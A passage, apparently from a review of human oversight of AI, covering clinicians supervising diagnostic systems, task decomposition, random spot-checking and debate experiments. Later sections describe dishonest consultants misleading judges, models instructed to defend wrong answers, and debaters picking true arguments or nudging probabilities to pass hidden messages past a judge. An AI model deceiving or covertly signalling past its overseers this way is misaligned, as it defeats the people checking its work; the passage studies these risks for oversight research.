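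The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have offered a reason for such results. They argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. If a system reports a broken rib on an X-ray and circles the fracture, a radiologist can check that spot in seconds. If it reports instead that the image resembles fractures in its training data, the radiologist still has to search the whole image. A system that reports no fracture has nothing to circle, which may be part of why the British readers did so poorly on the cancers that their AI had missed.

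Written medical advice is harder to check than a circle on a film. Ashoo divides the work into three parts: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, that the AI interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from all of them and suits the patient. A physician can do the first part quickly, much as Bowman and colleagues' participants looked up quotations in the story, but an answer can pass that check and still be wrong. The other two parts require reading the studies and weighing them against each other, which is most of what the physician would have done without the AI.

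Explanations also may not describe how the system reached its answer. Many explanation tools produce an approximate account after the system has made its prediction, and Sánchez notes that different tools can give contradictory accounts of the same prediction. A physician who finds such an account convincing may trust the system more without getting better at spotting its errors.

AI has helped physicians most where its advice is easy to check. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez reviews, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors using AI that points out possible growths during the procedure found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, against 40.4% without it. In both tasks, the AI points to a place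 for the physician to look. Sánchez suggests that this is why assistance has worked better for images than for open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. This is a hypothesis, because the trials did not vary how easy the advice was to check.

### Physicians who make a good system worse

Overseers can also reject correct advice. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI judged nine out of ten recordings correctly, but participants with its help averaged only 81%, less than they would have scored by always agreeing with it. The average participant therefore rejected one or two of its nine correct verdicts.

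Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a larger gap in open-ended diagnosis. Fifty physicians worked on complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and others with only conventional resources. According to Sánchez's summary, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

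A better workflow can recover much of this loss. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians the same cases and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with clinicians. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticized each proposed diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Everett and colleagues credit the workflow for the improvement over the earlier trial, since GPT-4 alone did about as well in both. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign anyone to use ordinary GPT-4, so differences between the physicians in the two trials may explain part of the gain.

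After seeing the AI's analysis, clinicians who had assessed the case first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lower in 12 and the same in 83. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, slightly above both groups, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Everett and colleagues found that the clinician could also sway the AI, even though the AI was meant to analyze each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% of the time when it had already received the clinician's answers. Agreement from an AI that has seen a physician's diagnoses is therefore weaker evidence that they are correct.

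So whether physicians should judge a case before or after seeing the AI's recommendation depends on how good the AI is. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first, particularly if an explanation came with it. Deferring would have helped in Everett and colleagues' trial, where the AI was usually right, but would be harmful with a system that had begun to fail. Judging first should be safer with a failing system, though it did not protect the participants in the heart-sound experiment.

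As diagnostic systems improve, a physician's veto becomes harder to justify by accuracy alone. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. According to the company's own account, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the system correctly diagnosed about 83% of the very hard cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. The physicians competed with the system rather than supervising it, so the result doesn't show how well they would have overseen it. But with a gap that wide, a physician who often overruled the system would need to choose those cases extremely well. In the trade press, Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) also raises the worry that physicians will hold better systems back.

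### Two standards for successful oversight

Whether these physicians succeeded depends on what oversight is supposed to achieve. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for success, which are that the physician and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than the physician would have done alone.

Whether oversight looks successful can depend on whether people using the AI are compared with the AI alone or with people working without it. In the last block of heart sounds, the AI got everything wrong, so participants beat it by 58 percentage points, but they did worse than people working without it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians with the AI did better than clinicians without it, but no better than the AI itself.

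A physician can meet either standard on its own without evaluating the AI's diagnoses. Almost anyone can meet the first if the AI is bad enough, and a physician can meet the second by ignoring the AI, or by approving everything if the AI is the better diagnostician. To meet both with a good AI, she has to distinguish its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. Take again the physician who is right 80% of the time, working with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of them is right in 98% of cases (1 − 0.20 × 0.10). Always deferring to the AI gives 90%, so oversight can add at most eight percentage points, and she gains all eight only if she overrules the AI exactly when it is wrong. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment and in the two GPT-4 trials, physicians with the AI's help scored below the AI alone, so on average they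 achieved none of this gain.

The first standard matters to a hospital that wants to know whether a physician's approval is worth the time. The second is whether patients would have been better off without the AI, so it matters more if the hospital is worried that the system will break.

Physicians' unaided skill may decline, however, which would make the second standard easier to pass. Sánchez reports that doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres who performed colonoscopies without AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use there, and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered three months on either side and was not randomized, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, a hospital that tested them now would be comparing the AI-assisted results with a lower baseline than it had before it bought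 the system.

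## Splitting a claim into parts that a person can check

Decomposition means splitting a claim or task into parts small enough to check one at a time, in the hope that many quick checks can replace one long one. It could help Joel, the loan officer who has the full file but only ten minutes. It does little for Marta, because splitting the question doesn't give her the file.

### Answers built from smaller answers

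*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed splitting up tasks that no person can judge directly, so that models can be trained on them. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. It would take about ten years to see how a design turned out, and a planner's immediate judgment may be poor. But the planner can ask smaller questions, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly. These questions can be split further, for instance into finding comparable projects and estimating their costs.

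Their method, iterated amplification, trains a model in a loop:

1. A person receives a question and thinks of sub-questions that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of the current model answer the sub-questions.
3. The person uses these answers to answer the original question.
4. The model trains to give the person's final answer directly, without the sub-questions.
5. The loop starts again with the improved model.

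At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer unaided. Once it can answer those easy questions, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. The method works only if a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. A small advantage is enough, because the model learns to match it and the person then works with better copies.

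Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model gets a rule for rearranging 64 items and must find where an item ends up after many rearrangements. To find its position after 20, the model can find its position after ten, then find where an item starting there would be after ten more. The model learned all five kinds almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

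However, the researchers replaced the person with a short program that they had written to split each puzzle the right way. The experiment showed that the training loop can work, but it did not test whether people can split real questions well, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. A person in the loop also has to take the model's sub-answers largely on trust.

### Judges who saw one step each

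The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument.

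Each judge saw only part of the review. Some saw the main claim and its sub-claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw a single sub-claim with its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought calls this method factored evaluation.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones. But Ought chose the scoring rule that gave this result after seeing the data. The rule set which estimate to use when judges disagreed about a step and how high that estimate had to be for the step to pass. Other reasonable settings gave much worse results.

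| Estimate used for each step | Needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 90% | 38% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% |

Since about half of the claims were true, 60% is only slightly better than accepting claims at random. The verdicts depended so heavily on the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even in arguments for false claims.

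Ought examined nine cases in which judges accepted a false claim, and found that in eight of them the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. Quotations could also mislead without their context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters, which made this hard to show. The expert also had no way to say that evidence was missing. A better design could fix this, so the experiment is stronger evidence against its rules than against decomposition in general.

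It also doesn't show that finer splitting helps. When judges saw quotations supporting the main claim directly, without sub-claims, they accepted nine true claims and two false ones under the best settings, which is almost as good as the result with sub-claims.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a model to summarize novels by splitting the task into parts. A rater would have to read a whole book to judge its summary properly, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. The team therefore cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized batches of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. Raters compared summaries of a single passage or batch. Having them read entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per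 piece of feedback.

For the final test, the team paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training, and rate the summaries. Of the best model's summaries, over 5% scored six out of seven and over 15% scored five. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average.

Raters scored the whole-book summaries well below the individual steps, because errors in the lower summaries carried through to the final one. During training, a rater judging a higher step compared the new summary with the summaries beneath it rather than with the book, so a summary could be faithful to its sources and still misstate the book.

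In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only part of the chapter and reported a proposal of marriage. A reader who doubts the proposal can trace it through the summaries to the original passage. But tracing helps only with errors that make a reader suspicious. It doesn't help when the model leaves out a detail because it seemed trivial, such as a clue in a mystery that turns out to be important 200 pages later.

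### How many checks are enough

Checking every part may still take too long, and people make mistakes even on small parts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what a fallible person can conclude from checking a few parts chosen at random. In its main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. She draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with her own records. She repeats this, rejecting the schedule at the first failure and accepting it after enough passes. The check is independent because the model cannot influence which requirements she draws or what her records contain.

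Suppose an argument has five steps and one of them is wrong. A random check misses the wrong step 80% of the time, so 14 checks all miss it with probability 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Now suppose the reviewer mishandles 2% of checks. Zhang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which these mistakes let false claims pass and make true claims fail. The chance of accepting the false claim rises only slightly, to 4.7%. But a true claim must pass all 14 checks, which happens with probability 0.98¹⁴, or 75%, so the reviewer could reject a quarter of sound arguments.

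Errors that affect only a few steps are much harder to find. If one step in 100 is wrong, a person who checks 14 random steps and makes no mistakes will find it only 13% of the time. The table shows what happens with more checks when the person gets 2% of them wrong. The same step can come up more than once.

| Number of checks | False claim accepted, 1 step in 5 wrong | False claim accepted, 1 step in 100 wrong | True claim accepted |
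|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 95% | 90% |
| 14 | 4.7% | 87% | 75% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 37% | 13% |
| 305 | under 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.2% |

In general, suppose a person carries out each check correctly with probability *c*, and a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability *q*. A false claim survives *n* checks with probability at most [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]ⁿ. If the model always supplies what the person asks for, a true claim survives with probability at least *c*ⁿ. Both bounds shrink as *n* grows, so the review needs enough checks to limit false acceptances, but not so many that it rejects too many true claims. Sometimes no number of checks meets both requirements. In the five-step example, keeping false acceptance below 5% takes at least 14 checks, but guaranteeing that a true claim has at least an 80% chance of being accepted allows at most 11.

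Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result for a schedule that breaks one of its 100 requirements. If the organizer checks requirements at random and handles 90% of checks correctly, she needs 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting the faulty schedule below 5%. Checking each requirement once would take only 100 checks and would settle the matter if she made no mistakes, so random checks are a poor way to find a single error in a long list.

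These calculations also assume that a person who looks at the faulty step will see the error. A dishonest system might build an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Some of the debate protocols described later try to prevent this. For formally written mathematics, a proof assistant can check every step, which removes human slips from those checks.

### When small checks beat one large check

A person could put the same total effort into checking the whole claim once instead of making many small checks. Small checks have two disadvantages, since each gets only a share of the effort and a true claim has to pass all of them. Zhang and colleagues show that small checks still give better guarantees if two conditions hold. The first is that each small check is so much easier than the large one that the review still meets its targets for both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting claims. The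 second is that the large check misses at least one of those targets.

Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and γ the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a true one. Let *a* be the chance that the model gives a usable answer. In a review of *n* small checks, it is enough if the person carries out each one correctly with probability of at least

max{ (1 − δ^(1/*n*)) / (1 − *q*), (1 − γ)^(1/*n*) / *a* }.

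The first term limits false acceptances, and the second limits false rejections. As the number of checks grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Small checks may therefore have to be more reliable than a large one, which is realistic only if they are much easier.

Their worked example is a claim that one grid of numbers is the product of two others, where all three grids have 20 rows and 20 columns. A person can check this by redoing the whole multiplication. Alternatively, she can pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by the second grid and then by the first, and compare the result with the column multiplied by the claimed product. If even one of the claimed product's 400 entries is wrong, the two results differ for at least half of the possible columns. Recalculating one random entry would have only a 1 in 400 chance of finding a single error.

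Zhang and colleagues set targets of 5% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection. They assume that a person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so she could accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time, which misses the first target. Five column tests need to be 98.9% reliable each, and they assume that each is just over 99% reliable. With these tests, she accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time, which meets both targets.

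However, this result depends on invented reliabilities. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would also meet both targets. Only experiments with people can show which assumption is more accurate.

No humans took part in the paper's simulations. A second language model acted as the verifier and chose its own challenges instead of making the prescribed random checks. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of these answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet had been told that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku did much worse on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence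 that an answer was correct.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Even small parts of a problem can require expertise that no single person has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides the experts' work by field rather than splitting the task into steps. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. In the paper's protocol, each option in a multiple-choice question belongs to one specialist's field. A randomly chosen specialist says whether the option in their field is correct. Usually it isn't, so the specialist rules out one option.

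These partial answers are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Suppose that there are four options per question and that the system chooses the ruled-out option 10% of the time. When the system is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random. The specialists therefore catch a third of its errors. If they catch errors on 10% of questions, the system must be wrong on about 30%, so its accuracy is about 70%. For *K* options, the formula is

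accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *s* − (*K* − 2),

where *s* is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option. Here that gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one, so the method needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/accuracy times as many answers for the same precision. That factor is about 3.9 in this example, and 71 with *K* = 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time.

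On questions from a medical licensing exam, 300 such partial answers gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7% for the model GPT-5-nano, the same as the complete answer key. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports, which a model had to sort into 16 industries. It estimated the model's accuracy at 11%, while ordinary labels gave an estimate of 19%.

Yin and colleagues produced the specialists' answers from the answer keys, so no specialist could be mistaken or unsure. Real specialists sometimes would be, especially about illnesses that fall between two fields. The formula also magnifies errors in *s*. With four options, an error of one percentage point in *s* shifts the estimated accuracy by three percentage points.

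The method could let a hospital see that its AI had become less accurate, which the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had no way to do. It would be less useful to a physician deciding about one patient, because she would usually learn only that one diagnosis is wrong.

### Questions that splitting can spoil

Recent experiments suggest that dividing up the material can help people check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates check AI-written solutions to school maths problems. Some read the reasoning as ordinary text, while others used interactive versions that, for example, showed one step at a time or drew the steps as a diagram. Students who read ordinary text found the exact faulty step 66% of the time, compared with 79% to 85% for those who used the interactive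 versions.

Those versions also added colours and a summary of the problem, so splitting may not explain all of the improvement. Nine out of ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have judged 90% of them correctly, compared with 86% for the best group. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how often students would reject correct solutions, which is the main risk in Zhang and colleagues' calculation.

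Splitting a problem may also help because people can work on the parts without seeing the AI's verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's answers helped people when it was right but produced no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This difference did not appear among people who answered sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers. In fact-checking experiments from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

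Splitting a claim can also remove what people are supposed to judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a review, reports that sub-questions helped people with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely for detecting deception. The sub-questions brought out what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A reader can check a date on its own, but may notice deception only by comparing several statements that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem with novels, where love or resentment can build up through details too small to appear in any chapter summary.

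Other tasks split into parts that are hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a new AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). One sub-question might be how much an experiment on a different model reveals about this agent, and experts could disagree about that even after reading the experiment carefully. Splitting still helps if the sub-question is easier than the original question. But if the judge gives the experiment too much weight, every conclusion that relies on it may be wrong, even if all the other parts are correct.

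## Debates before judges who know less than the debaters

A person who checks random parts of a long argument will probably miss a single bad step, but an opponent who understands the argument could point straight to it. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, so each has a reason to find the worst flaw in the other's case.

### Why a liar should lose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed this kind of debate. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. Both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

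Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether the last statement settles the question, without comparing every merit of every destination. An agent that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has admitted that its first answer was wrong. If both agents always choose their strongest reply, the judge can decide from one short line of argument without hearing all the others they might have had.

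Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and an agent trained to win debates will learn to be honest. But on subjects where lies are easy to tell and hard to expose, the same training will reward lying. Irving and colleagues had a mathematical argument for an idealized judge, but experiments were needed to test whether the claim holds for human judges.

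Their own experiment used as its judge a program trained to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The liar could choose unhelpful pixels but could not fake any, and the judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time.

Because AI systems in 2018 were worse than people at most tasks, Irving and colleagues suggested giving debaters information that the judge couldn't see, as a substitute for greater ability. They were therefore proposing to test debate on an information asymmetry like Marta's, although they had designed it for a complexity barrier like Joel's.

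### Judges who could not read the story

The first tests with people found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, the set of story questions from the sandwiching experiment. Hired writers argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one and supported it with quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also saw the quotations, but adding the arguments didn't help.

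Those arguments did not respond to each other, so the team ran a second experiment that added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes per judgment (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). Judges chose the right answer 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both experiments the judges could search the story but had little time, so their position was closer to Joel's than to Marta's.

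Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Both debaters had read the story, and each defended one of two answers to a question about it. They could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that nobody could pass off an invented one. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue the debate.

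As a comparison, the team introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The team assigned the expert the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge, although a good model is right much more than half the time.

Judges reached the right verdict in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The scoring rule shows how badly a consultant could mislead them. A judge who gave the right answer a probability of *p* and asked for *t* extra rounds scored

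log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, and one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges who questioned a consultant would have scored better on average by saying 50% at once.

In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the honest debater can quote that evidence, but only if they think of it. The honest debater failed to present important evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

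The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges of its consultancies were right 87% of the time in those cases, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer. Michael and colleagues also attribute the result to GPT-4 quoting much less of the story than people did and often repeating the same quotations.

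In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each argument and having a model choose the most convincing. They again hid the story from the judges and marked genuine quotations. This time, both human and AI judges were clearly more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

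| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also tested more and less persuasive models with an AI judge. With more persuasive models, the judge was more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. The extra skill helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one, which would make sense if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

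Judges may benefit more from hearing a case for each answer than from hearing the two sides rebut each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer. On easy questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and 73.5% with only one. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultancy came from having an advocate for each answer, and the rebuttals added at most about four percentage points.

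### When the judge has the same information

Debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can leave a judge worse off than no help at all. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also compares debate with letting the judge answer alone. The judges were language models, and the tasks included mathematics, coding and logic as well as questions about texts hidden from the judge.

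Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Compared with giving the judge no help, debate improved accuracy when only the debaters could see the text. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than they were.

A likely reason is that a genuine quotation can settle a question about a story the judge cannot see, even if the judge reasons poorly. In mathematics, the judge already has the whole problem and has to follow the reasoning, which weak judges find difficult.

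### People who started with the wrong belief

The judges in the hidden-story experiments had no opinion about the stories beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological topics. Roughly half of the people started with a false belief about the topic.

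One topic was supersonic aircraft. The judges first said whether they believed such aircraft existed. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s, one that the government banned supersonic passenger flights and the other that it funded research and gave up. Someone who thinks nobody has built a supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the second, which is false. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. They could not look anything up, and the debates had no verified quotations.

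| What the judges did | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate on a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% |
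| Read a debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the first experiment, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one after a debate, and four changed from right to wrong. A change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect (*p* = 0.028). Among people who questioned a consultant, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

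But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People who began with a false belief about the topic went from 20% correct to 44%, so most were still wrong. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve, and the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance.

The other experiments provide firmer evidence. In two of them, people read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Adding these people to the first group gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Fifty-eight judges changed to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The average benefit was about ten points, smaller than the headline result of 16 points. The discussions that followed made no significant difference.

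Voting produced the highest accuracy, especially when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Irving and colleagues had suggested majority votes as a remedy for individual judges' biases. But Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the voting results reuse the individual judges' answers and are not separate evidence that debate works.

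Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. In that experiment, 89 people read about one question and then answered another on the same topic. Their improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Carro and colleagues base their suggestion on these people ending up about as accurate as those who answered the question debated. But the uncertainty range for the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit carries over.

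Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the experimenters instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, some improved after a debate and others did not. Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than small ones.

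Carro and colleagues think the stronger models had little to gain because they already knew many of the facts. This matters for plans to save money by replacing human judges with weaker models.

The people in these experiments mainly lacked facts. The questions required no long chain of reasoning, and an internet search might have answered many of them. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, so some answers they counted as correct may be disputable.

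### Judges who favour the AI's answer

In practice, judges will often know which answer the AI prefers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing this makes judges look for reasons to agree. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

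After this research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But they were right only 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 also suggested what to research, and they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer.

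Recchia and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation for why Bowman and colleagues' participants outscored both the model and unaided people. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which would raise their scores without helping them catch the model's mistakes. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. But people probably also ask more about harder questions, so this pattern does not prove that they deferred.

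Defenders of debate can reply that an opponent supplies contrary evidence that a biased judge would not look for. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) supports this with an experiment on claims about COVID-19. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views. Among mainstream judges who started and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20% after consultancies and by 10% after debates. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, too, more people abandoned wrong answers than right ones after a debate.

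These experiments compared debate with a consultant that had to defend an assigned answer. Recchia and colleagues argue that the fairer comparison is with a model that chooses its own answer and is usually right. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten that baseline. They did not test a full debate, but in a smaller experiment with GPT-3.5, people who could question the model and read one argument for each answer scored 73%, while the model alone scored 75%. Debate may help judges resist a model that argues for a wrong answer, but there is little evidence that it helps them outperform a model that is usually right.

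### True statements chosen for another purpose

A debate can end in the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) notes that a debater can often win with any of several true arguments, and can choose among them to serve a hidden aim.

Suppose Marta judges debates about loan refusals, and one debater can win each case by citing either the applicant's missed payments or their low income. If it always cites missed payments for applicants from one district and low income for everyone else, Marta may conclude that people in that district are unreliable, even though every statement is true and every verdict is right. The opposing debater has no reason to object, because correcting her impression of the district would not change who wins.

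Holland and colleagues show mathematically that when one side in a debate reports a series of probabilities, it can use them to convey information about an unrelated question. The judge has to tolerate small errors, so the debater can shift each figure slightly without losing. The amount of information conveyed by these shifts can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues add a check for errors that persist across several rounds, which makes more work for the judge.

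They measure how much information the transcript contains, whether or not a human judge would notice it or draw a false conclusion from it. The objection means that a high rate of correct verdicts does not show that a debate was harmless, though it does not imply that the verdicts are wrong.

### Advisers who try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose having the models cooperate instead of compete. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge makes the final decision.

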